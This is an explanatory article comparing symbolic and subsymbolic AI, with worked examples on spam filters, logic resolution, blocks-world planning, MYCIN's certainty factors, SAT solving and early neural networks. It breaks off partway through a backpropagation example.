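# Symbolic and subsymbolic artificial intelligence

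## What separates symbolic from subsymbolic AI?

Researchers commonly divide artificial intelligence (AI) techniques into symbolic and subsymbolic ones. A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit structures, such as rules, logical formulas or programs, and applies step-by-step procedures to them. Expert systems, for example, apply rules written by hand from the knowledge of human specialists. A subsymbolic system stores knowledge in many numerical values, none of which need stand for a concept that people have a word for. The main subsymbolic systems are neural networks, which consist of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts these weights. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text. Neural networks now dominate the field, as symbolic methods did in its early decades.

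A small task shows the difference. Suppose a program has to decide whether an email is spam. A symbolic filter might consist of three rules, tried in order:

1. If the sender is in the user's address book, deliver the message.
2. If the message asks for a password and links to a site other than the sender's own, mark it as spam.
3. If the subject line contains the word "winner", mark it as spam.

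Everything else goes to the inbox. Those three rules contain all the filter's information about spam. The procedure that runs them tries each in turn and stops at the first whose condition holds. It would work just as well for sorting job applications. A user whose chess club newsletter keeps disappearing can find rule 3, see the problem and write an exception.

A weighted-sum filter has no such rules. It counts how often each word of a long vocabulary occurs in the message, multiplies each count by a number belonging to that word, and adds up the results:

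score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the count of word i and wᵢ is its weight. If the score passes a threshold, the message is classified as spam. Suppose "winner" has a weight of 2.3, "invoice" 0.4 and "meeting" −1.1, all other words in the message have weights of zero, and the threshold is 3. A message with "winner" twice and the other two words once each scores 4.6 + 0.4 − 1.1 = 3.9, so it is classified as spam. A training procedure, rather than a person, chose these weights by adjusting the whole list until the scores agreed with the labels people had already given to many messages. The knowledge is stored in the list as a whole, and no single weight determines whether a message is spam.

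Even so, each weight in this filter belongs to a word that a person can look up. A neural network with intermediate units between the words and the verdict is further from symbolic AI, since those units need not correspond to anything a person can name. Working filters also combine the two approaches. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, runs a list of readable, symbolic tests on each message and gives each test a numerical weight. Flach's *Machine Learning* gives the same formula as above for this filter, except that xᵢ is 1 if test i succeeds and 0 if it does not, and the threshold is 5.

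### Physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon gave the classic account of symbolic AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed text of their Turing Award lecture. The paper defines a physical symbol system, in which symbols are physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger structures called expressions. An expression consists of several symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so it produces a changing collection of them over time.

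An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process the system can carry out. A programmer might store the password rule as (IF (AND (ASKS-FOR PASSWORD) (LINKS-TO OTHER-SITE)) (MARK SPAM)). The token PASSWORD designates because it lets the program's behaviour depend on whether the message asks for a password. MARK SPAM designates a process, and the program interprets it by moving the message to the spam folder.

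A symbol in this sense is a discrete token that stands for something and combines with other tokens into expressions that a procedure operates on. The tokens are arbitrary. If the programmer replaced PASSWORD with XQ7 throughout, the filter would work as before. Newell and Simon added that expressions must stay the same until a process changes them, that the system must be able to build any expression and hold an essentially unlimited number, and that it must have an expression for every process it can perform. General-purpose computers come close to this description, and LISP, a programming language built around lists of symbols, comes closer.

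The idea that symbols in a machine can stand for something came later than the idea of manipulating them by rules. Formal logic had treated reasoning as the rule-based manipulation of meaningless tokens, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that a machine could carry out such manipulation from a description of it. Newell and Simon dated the idea of symbols that stand for something to 1956, when list processing was invented. In list processing, a list in memory holds the addresses of other lists, so one pattern gives access to another.

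From this definition they drew the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any system showing general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" they meant behaviour of the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

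They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. They supported sufficiency with twenty years of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some natural language. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where symbol-manipulating programs reproduced the steps that people reported while thinking aloud. They also counted the absence of any specific rival hypothesis as evidence, but this support is weak because it lasts only until a rival appears.

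The hypothesis's claim of necessity is also easier to test than its claim of sufficiency. A symbolic program's failure is weak evidence against sufficiency, because a defender can always answer that the program was too small or badly organized. A single generally intelligent system that was not a symbol system would disprove necessity. A generally intelligent neural network would therefore disprove it only if the network did not count as a symbol system.

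### Subsymbols

The rival to symbolic AI came from connectionism, the modelling of mental processes with neural networks. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) defined subsymbols as constituents of symbols, and later writers built on this definition. A symbolic model represents a concept with one token, whereas a subsymbolic model uses the activities of many units, each of which also helps code many other concepts. Similarly, fetching an item from memory is a single step in a symbolic program but the outcome of many small numerical calculations in a subsymbolic model.

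One of Smolensky's examples is a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tenses. A symbolic program for this task would contain tokens for "go" and "went". The network instead represented "go" as a large pattern of activity over units for tiny features of sound in context, such as whether a rounded sound comes between a front sound and a back sound.

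Smolensky placed this kind of description, the subconceptual level, between two others. At the conceptual level, theorists describe thinking in terms of the concepts that people consciously use, as symbolic models do. At the neural level, they describe the brain's cells. Units at the subconceptual level are closer to concepts in what they represent and closer to neurons in how they compute. They only loosely resemble neurons, though. Among other differences, Smolensky noted that units have no position in space and exchange one type of signal, while neurons exchange many.

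He used the term "intuitive processor" for the part of the mind responsible for perception, fluent speech and most other skilled performance. His central hypothesis was that a complete, formal and precise account of it is possible only at the level below concepts. Rules written in terms of concepts would then describe intuition approximately but well enough for many purposes, much as classical mechanics describes a world that obeys quantum mechanics. He expected conceptual descriptions to be reasonably precise for conscious rule-following, such as a novice working through instructions.

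This directly contradicts the necessity claim, at least for a large part of human intelligence. Smolensky set out to formulate the position without trying to prove it. He wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had the computational power for high-level cognitive tasks.

### Networks on symbol-manipulating computers

An obvious objection to the distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic AI is that almost every neural network runs as a program on an ordinary digital computer, which is the nearest thing there is to a physical symbol system. Among the few exceptions are the chips reviewed in *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (Foradori, Auslender and colleagues, 2026), in which interfering light waves carry out a network's multiplications directly. If all the other networks are symbol-manipulating programs, the distinction seems to disappear.

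For Smolensky, whether a program is a symbolic model of a task depends on what its symbols stand for. In a program that simulates a neural network, the symbols stand for the activity of a unit or the strength of a connection rather than for passwords or spam, so the program contains symbols but is not a symbolic model of the task. Conversely, a rule interpreter built out of network units is still symbolic.

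Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, distinguishes the two by asking which items a computing system operates on and which items carry meaning. In a symbolic system, these are the same items. The program manipulates the token ELEPHANT, and that token represents elephants. In a subsymbolic system, the program operates on items smaller than the representations. It updates individual units and connections, while a pattern across many of them represents an elephant.

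Chalmers argues that LISP does not compute below the level of meaning, even though ELEPHANT is itself a pattern of bits. The bits always move together, and any other eight would serve as well because they are only a label. In a network's pattern, by contrast, each unit has a separate effect on what happens next, and swapping the pattern for "elephant" with the pattern for "dog" would wreck the system. Under the test's second clause, a system still counts as symbolic if someone can redescribe its whole computation as operations on symbols at a higher level.

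Some defenders of the symbol system hypothesis broadened the meaning of "symbol". In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon counted ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images, as a physical symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected that this "burst the seams" of the hypothesis. The objection is sound, because if every number in a computer is a symbol, the hypothesis claims little more than that computers can in principle be intelligent, and researchers can no longer use it to decide which kind of program to write. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, judged that work with neural networks and cognitive architectures had weakened the original claim but that nothing satisfactory had yet replaced it.

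### Four contrasts and the hard cases

In practice people use the two labels more loosely than Chalmers did. Foradori and colleagues, in a short comparison, give symbolic AI discrete variables, deterministic rules and addressable memory, and give subsymbolic AI many simple interacting units whose parameters come from learning. Descriptions like this fit the extremes. They also bundle together several contrasts that can come apart:

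- **Explicit or implicit knowledge.** Can a person read what the system knows as statements about the task?
- **Hand-written or learned.** Did a person compose the knowledge, or did a procedure extract it from examples?
- **Discrete or continuous.** Does the system work with separate tokens and yes/no values, or with quantities that vary smoothly?
- **Brain-inspired or not.** Did the designers take the brain as a model?

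Only the contrast between explicit and implicit knowledge matches the definitions above. The other contrasts usually accompany it for historical reasons, because people wrote the early symbolic systems by hand and based the first neural networks on an idealized picture of nerve cells. But they don't always coincide. A network that gives each concept its own unit resembles a brain and computes with continuous values, yet Chalmers classed it as symbolic because the units it operates on are also the ones that represent concepts.

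| Technique | Knowledge | Origin | Values | Natural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | explicit | usually learned | mostly discrete | none |
| Bayesian network | explicit | either | continuous | none |
| Fuzzy logic | explicit | usually hand-written | continuous | none |
| Evolutionary algorithm | depends on what evolves | learned | either | evolution |
| Learned logic program | explicit | learned | discrete | none |
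| Language model | implicit in the weights, explicit in the text | learned | continuous inside, discrete tokens in and out | the brain, loosely |

A decision tree classifies something through a series of questions, such as whether a message's sender is known or whether the message contains a link. An algorithm usually builds the tree from examples, but the tree is symbolic because it is a set of rules. Decision trees also show why the division between symbolic and subsymbolic AI is a matter of degree. A tree with six questions is easy to read, but a filter that takes a vote among five hundred large trees is too big for anyone to understand as a whole, even though its individual questions are just as readable.

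Bayesian networks and fuzzy logic are symbolic systems that work with continuous values. A Bayesian network links named variables, such as "spam" and "contains a link", and attaches probabilities to the links. Each number has a stated meaning. For example, 0.7 might be the probability that a message contains a link, given that it is spam. Fuzzy logic lets statements be true to a degree, so that "this message is long" can have a truth value of 0.6, but it combines such statements using ordinary, readable rules. Surveys still often group fuzzy logic with neural networks because both depart from strict yes/no logic.

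Evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones, can be symbolic or subsymbolic, depending on whether the candidates are small programs or lists of weights. According to the Apache SpamAssassin project wiki, a genetic algorithm (a common kind of evolutionary algorithm) set the scores of the spam filter's tests in versions up to 3.0.0, and a perceptron, a neural network with a single unit, then replaced it. Both methods produced knowledge in the same form, one number per test. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, reported that the perceptron needed about 15 seconds of computing, compared with several hours for the genetic algorithm.

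Symbolic AI systems can learn explicit rules that no person wrote. A system that learns logic programs, for instance, can take some family relationships and a few examples of grandparents and search for a rule that covers those examples. It may return "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z".

Language models are harder to classify. Their knowledge is stored in weights, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts them on this basis with Soar, a program that models human thought by explicitly storing and manipulating symbols. But language models read and write text made of discrete tokens, which stand for things and combine into expressions. When a model writes out the steps of a calculation and uses each step to produce the next, it is operating on symbols outside its weights, through a process that is not itself written in symbols. Smolensky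 outlined a similar idea in 1988, suggesting that a network competent in language could store verbal rules as patterns of activity and follow them one at a time.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses symbolic and subsymbolic descriptions to answer different questions about the same system. It follows the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the question of what problem a system solves from the question of which processes and representations it uses to solve it. Language models learn from human language, computer code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generate. A symbolic account can therefore correctly describe the problem such a network has learned to solve, while a subsymbolic account describes how it approximates a solution. The paper leaves open the possibility that a trained network gets its results by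 implementing a symbolic system internally. If one does, and the symbolic account of it is complete, the second clause of Chalmers's test would classify that network as symbolic. Classifying a network therefore requires examining how it works internally, not just knowing how engineers built it.

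## How does a symbolic system represent knowledge and reason?

The designers of symbolic systems write knowledge in four main forms:

- Logical formulas express facts and general claims in a precise notation. For example, parent(Ann, Bob) means that Ann is a parent of Bob.
- If-then rules attach a conclusion or an action to a condition, as in "if the battery is flat, charge it".
- Semantic networks link concepts with labelled arrows. An arrow marked "is a" might run from "canary" to "bird", and another from "bird" to "animal".
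- Frames describe a typical thing as a form with slots to fill in. A frame for birds might have a slot for means of travel, with "flying" as the default.

These forms overlap. A programmer can rewrite each arrow of a semantic network as a logical formula, such as is_a(canary, bird). Default assumptions are harder to translate into logic. A system that assumes a bird can fly has to withdraw that assumption when someone adds that the bird is a penguin, but in standard logic a new fact never removes an old conclusion.

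### Matching and chaining

Suppose a system contains two facts and the grandparent rule:

1. parent(Ann, Bob)
2. parent(Bob, Cara)
3. If parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z), then grandparent(X, Z)

X, Y and Z are variables, which can stand for anyone. To use the rule, the system must find values for them that make the rule's conditions identical to known facts. This matching is called unification. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) gave an algorithm for it that became standard. The algorithm compares two expressions from left to right until it reaches a difference. If one of the differing parts is a variable that does not occur inside the other part, the algorithm substitutes the other part for that variable everywhere and compares again. Otherwise the match fails.

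To match likes(X, mother(X)) with likes(Bob, Y), the algorithm first sets X = Bob, which turns mother(X) into mother(Bob), and then sets Y = mother(Bob). It will not match X with mother(X), because the substitution would go on forever. Robinson proved that the algorithm always stops, since every substitution removes a variable. It also finds the most general match, of which any other match is a special case.

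Forward chaining starts from the facts. Matching the rule's first condition with parent(Ann, Bob) gives X = Ann and Y = Bob. The second condition then becomes parent(Bob, Z), which matches the other fact if Z = Cara. Both conditions hold, so the system adds grandparent(Ann, Cara) to its store. It also tries matching the first condition with parent(Bob, Cara), but finds no child of Cara to satisfy the second. No further conclusions follow, so it stops.

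Backward chaining starts from a question, such as "Who is Ann a grandparent of?", written as grandparent(Ann, W). The question matches the rule's conclusion, with X = Ann and Z = W. The system now has two smaller questions to answer, parent(Ann, Y) and parent(Y, W). It answers the first using the fact about Ann, which gives Y = Bob, and the second using the fact about Bob, which gives W = Cara.

Forward chaining suits a system that has to react to new data, such as an alarm monitor, but it derives everything it can, including conclusions nobody wants. With ten thousand families in the store, backward chaining would still search only Ann's descendants, provided the system can look up facts by name.

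### Proof by contradiction

Chaining works well for rules with a single conclusion, but many statements, such as "Ann is in Paris or in Rome", do not have that form. Robinson's paper introduced resolution, a more general method that covers all of first-order logic. This is the standard logic of objects, their properties and relations, and the words "all" and "some". To prove a statement, the system assumes that it is false and derives a contradiction.

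The system first turns everything into clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. "If P and Q, then R" becomes "not P, or not Q, or R". The family example, with the conclusion denied, looks like this:

1. not parent(X, Y) or not parent(Y, Z) or grandparent(X, Z)
2. parent(Ann, Bob)
3. parent(Bob, Cara)
4. not grandparent(Ann, Cara)

A resolution step takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other containing the negation of a matching statement. It unifies the two statements, cancels them and joins whatever remains into a new clause:

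5. From 1 and 4, with X = Ann and Z = Cara: not parent(Ann, Y) or not parent(Y, Cara)
6. From 5 and 2, with Y = Bob: not parent(Bob, Cara)
7. From 6 and 3: the empty clause

An empty clause has no alternatives left, so it cannot be true. The denial in clause 4 therefore contradicts the other three clauses, and Ann must be Cara's grandparent.

Robinson designed resolution for machines. Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to check at a glance, and he saw no reason to hold a computer to that limit. One of his examples is a theorem in algebra that resolution proves in three steps. If multiplication is associative, and the equations x·a = b and a·y = b can always be solved for x and y, then there is an element that leaves every element unchanged when it multiplies them on the right.

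The larger gain was efficiency. Earlier programs replaced the variables with specific terms and then checked the results for contradictions, so they had to try enormous numbers of terms. Robinson gave a pair of contradictory clauses for which such a program would have to build a set of at least 10⁶⁰ terms. Resolution finds the contradiction in one step, because unification computes the terms needed.

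### Search and planning

Resolution defines which steps are allowed but not which one to take, and a large set of clauses may allow thousands. Newell and Simon made this choice central to their account of intelligence. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that a symbol system solves problems by generating expressions and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution. If every expression leads to B others, D steps produce B to the power D possibilities. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, ten turns can unfold in about 590 trillion ways. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which possibilities to explore first.

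In planning, the system searches for a series of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and later planners adopted much of its notation. A state is a set of logical formulas. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, a list of formulas to delete and a list of formulas to add. If block C sits on block A, for example, the robot can move C to the table:

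- Preconditions: on(C, A), clear(C)
- Delete: on(C, A)
- Add: on(C, table), clear(A)

Here "clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. All formulas not on the delete list still hold after the action. This convention avoids the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged.

Cordell Green's earlier planner expressed both the actions and the goal in logic and used resolution to prove that a final state satisfying the goal existed. This mixed two searches, one through possible states of the world and one through possible proofs, and Nilsson and Fikes blamed the mixture for "gross inefficiency". STRIPS used a theorem prover only to check what was true within a state. If the prover failed to prove the goal, the unfinished part of the proof showed what was missing, and STRIPS looked for actions that would supply it. When such an action was not yet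 possible, its preconditions became the next goal. This strategy of finding a difference and then an action to reduce it came from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s.

Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that stacking blocks has been by far the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s, despite having little practical importance. Suppose block C is on block A, A and block B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. The robot moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it, so it has three possible first moves.

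A simple heuristic counts the blocks that are not yet resting on the right thing, and the planner prefers the move that leaves the fewest of them. A stricter heuristic also counts a block if anything beneath it is misplaced.

| First move | Blocks on the wrong support | Blocks misplaced, counting those beneath |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| B onto C | 2 | 3 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |

The simple heuristic gives a tie. Putting B on C achieves part of the goal, but it buries A under two blocks, so the robot can only undo the move. Best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far, recovers from this mistake but does extra work. With the more careful heuristic, the planner chooses the right first move, then puts B on C and A on B, which completes the shortest possible plan.

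Three blocks have only 13 arrangements. Six are single towers, six have a tower of two beside a single block, and one has every block on the table. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have 58,941,091, and twenty have about 3.3 × 10²⁰. Listing every state in advance is therefore practical only for small problems, so planners generate states as they search and use heuristics to avoid most of them.

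Finding a plan is easy even with many blocks, because the robot can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, moving no block more than twice. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have no known efficient method. The hard part is deciding which of several actions best serves many goals at once. The trap in the three-block example, a well-known puzzle for early planners called Sussman's anomaly, is easy to avoid with the right algorithm.

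Faster computers help less than one might expect, because with 30 moves to consider at each turn, a machine a thousand times faster can look only about two turns further ahead. Newell and Simon observed that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, and they doubted that brute-force search would ever produce good chess. They were proved wrong about chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

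### Uncertain rules in MYCIN

The grandparent rule has no exceptions, whereas most medical knowledge does. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on treating serious infections. The laboratory often needs a day or two to identify a bacterium, and the physician may have to choose a drug before then. van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, described a program that had grown to about 500 rules. In plain English, rule 36 reads roughly as follows:

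- If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a violet dye used to classify bacteria), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN worked by backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about identity and tried to establish their conditions, which led it to further rules. When no rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the physician for it. The physician could type WHY in response, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that had led to that one.

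Physicians could attach certainty factors to their answers too. MYCIN took the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If the stain and the shape were certain but growth without oxygen had a certainty of 0.8, the result was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. MYCIN ignored conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less.

Several rules might support the same conclusion. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, printed another rule about *Bacteroides*, from an earlier version of the system. It applies when bacteria have infected the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the digestive tract. Its certainty factor is 0.7. MYCIN combined two positive factors with this formula:

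CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁)

If both rules applied with complete certainty, the result would be 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. The second rule closes 70% of the gap between 0.6 and 1. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives the same result, and positive evidence alone cannot raise the total above 1.

The formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, even if they all rest on nearly the same observation. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the scheme was ordinary probability theory with hidden assumptions that pieces of evidence are independent. He also showed that it could rank hypotheses in the wrong order, because a certainty factor measures the share of the gap to certainty that the evidence closes. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another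 from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more likely, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.75.

These defects did little harm in MYCIN itself. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, describes how two of them, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, rounded the certainty factors in all the rules to increasingly coarse scales and reran ten cases. The recommended treatment stayed the same in every case when six values from 0 to 1 were permitted, and changed in three when only 0, 0.5 and 1 were. Small errors in the numbers rarely mattered because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and one drug often covers many possible organisms. Adams doubted that the scheme would do as well in other fields. Heckerman and Shortliffe later concluded, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, overcome many of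 its limitations.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with physicians. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist rating it considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

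| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
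| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings, so the study is better evidence that it matched specialists than that it surpassed them. Even the top score was low because the raters disagreed. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. The study was also small and covered only the choice of drugs. MYCIN worked from summaries in which people had already recorded the relevant findings, which is easier than dealing with a patient. Yu and colleagues left open whether physicians would accept the program and whether it would improve care. Companies later sold expert systems built on similar lines, with mixed commercial results.

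### Guarantees and limits

MYCIN's numbers did not prove that its conclusions were right. Logical inference can offer two guarantees. A procedure is sound if it derives only statements that follow from the premises, and complete if it can derive every statement that follows. Robinson proved that resolution is both, in the sense that it can reach the empty clause exactly when a set of clauses is contradictory. Soundness does not protect against false premises. If someone enters the wrong mother for Cara, the system will derive the wrong grandparent even though every step is valid.

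Completeness also puts no limit on how long resolution runs. For example, the clauses "zero is a number" and "if x is a number, so is the number after x" do not contradict each other, so there is no empty clause to find. Plain resolution still goes on deriving that 1 is a number, that 2 is a number, and so on forever. Robinson's remedy for this case lets a program safely delete any clause containing a statement that no other clause could cancel. Deleting the second clause here stops the process.

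No collection of such remedies can work in every case, because in 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. First-order logic is only semidecidable, meaning that a complete procedure will eventually prove any conclusion that follows but may run forever on one that doesn't. Someone watching it run cannot in general tell whether a proof will appear.

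Propositional logic avoids this problem because its statements are simply true or false and contain no variables standing for objects. Its basic computational problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether the statements can be made true or false so that every clause in a given set holds. A program can always find out by trying every combination. With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 100 statements give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking a billion a second would take roughly 40 trillion years. Better algorithms exist, but all known ones take exponential time on the hardest cases. This limit carries over to other kinds of reasoning. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, derived minimum running times for planning, some of them by assuming that satisfiability requires exponential time.

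A closely related approach, constraint programming, describes a problem as a set of variables, their possible values and restrictions on how the values can combine. Sudoku is a familiar example, and scheduling is a common practical use. Gene Freuder, a pioneer of the field, says in *Thinking big* (Scallan, 2026) that its algorithms can in theory solve any problem stated this way, but that "it might take the age of the universe".

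### Learning from conflicts

In practice, engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs and software, on problems with many thousands of variables and sometimes millions. (In propositional logic, a variable is a statement that may be true or false.) A solver assigns a value to one variable, works out what the clauses then force other variables to be, and repeats this until it has either satisfied every clause or violated one. Suppose that the problem includes these clauses:

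1. not A or not C or D
2. not A or not D or E
3. not D or not E

The solver makes A true, assigns values to twenty variables unrelated to these clauses, and then makes C true. Clause 1 now forces D to be true and clause 2 forces E to be true, which violates clause 3.

A simple solver would go back, make C false and continue. It wouldn't record the cause of the conflict, so it could run into the same conflict each time it changed one of the twenty unrelated variables and tried C again. Those twenty variables have about a million combinations.

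A modern solver looks for the cause of the failure. Clause 3 failed because D and E were both true, and E was true because of clause 2. Resolving the two clauses cancels E and leaves "not A or not D". The solver adds this new clause to its list, undoes the twenty irrelevant choices and returns to the point where it had set only A. There the new clause forces D to be false, and clause 1 then forces C to be false. The new clause prevents the solver from ever repeating this conflict and may rule out many other combinations it has not yet tried.

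João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this technique, conflict-driven clause learning, in a solver called GRASP in 1996. Later solvers added ways to find forced values quickly, to concentrate on variables involved in recent conflicts, and to restart the search when progress is slow while keeping the learned clauses. Every learned clause follows from the original ones, so the method remains sound. When a problem has no solution, the list of learned clauses provides a proof that a separate program can check.

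In 1965, Robinson thought that the best existing method for clauses without object variables, by Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, would be hard to improve on. For such clauses, he considered his own resolution rule far less efficient and only of theoretical interest. Modern solvers combine the two, using resolution only to analyse conflicts. They do well on many industrial problems because a few variables often determine most of the others, and a conflict usually involves only a small part of the problem. Researchers still cannot reliably predict which problems will be easy.

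Some very simple problems remain hard. For example, one set of clauses states that each of n + 1 pigeons has its own hole, although there are only n holes. A child can see that this is impossible, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of it grows exponentially with n. A solver that relies on learned clauses alone is in effect building a resolution proof, so it also needs exponential time.

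## How does a subsymbolic system learn and store knowledge?

A neural network learns by adjusting numbers it already has, and a new fact is usually stored as small changes in many of them. A satisfiability solver, by contrast, learns from a conflict by adding a readable clause to its list.

### Units and the limits of a single layer

The word-counting spam filter is a neural network with one unit. A unit passes its weighted sum through a fixed function. In the filter, this function is a threshold that turns the score into 1 ("spam") or 0. Many networks use a smooth curve instead. A straight line would not work, because several layers of straight-line units only compute another weighted sum, which a single unit could compute.

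In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a threshold unit with a simple training rule. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule raises the weights of the active inputs and lowers the threshold. For the opposite mistake, it does the reverse. If some setting of the weights and threshold gives the right answer for every example, the rule will find such a setting.

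For some tasks there is no such setting. The best-known is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to meet four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0 the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ is at least 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so w₁ is greater than θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so w₂ is greater than θ.
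- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ is at most θ.

If both weights are greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, the sum is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained the difficulty in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986). A network without intermediate units tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but exclusive-or requires the same output for inputs that differ in both digits, such as 00 and 11. Adding one intermediate, or hidden, unit solves the problem. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

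| Inputs | Total at hidden unit | Hidden unit's output | Total at output unit | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed many limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They knew that hidden units could overcome these limits. With enough hidden units and the right connections, a network can match any set of input patterns to any outputs. But nobody had a learning rule for those connections that was as dependable as Rosenblatt's. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, Papert later wrote that people read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, when it had shown much less.

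### Gradient descent and backpropagation

The rule that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed begins with a measure of error, now usually called the loss. For one output o and a desired output t, they used

E = ½(t − o)²

and added this up over all outputs and examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a slope, and a threshold has none, because its output stays flat and then jumps. They therefore replaced it with the logistic function, o = 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope is o(1 − o).

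The slope is easy to find for weights that lead into an output unit, since the training example supplies the desired output. Nobody supplies a desired output for a hidden unit. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output and giving each hidden unit a share of the error that depends on how strongly it influenced the units after it. The change to a weight is then

change = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × output of the sending unit

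Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a row. The input is 1 and its weight is 1.39, so the hidden unit's output is about 0.8. The weight from there to the output unit is 1.5, and the output unit also adds a constant of −1.2, called a bias, which does the job of a threshold. Its total is 1.5 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0, so the network's output is 0.5. The desired output is 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update goes as follows:

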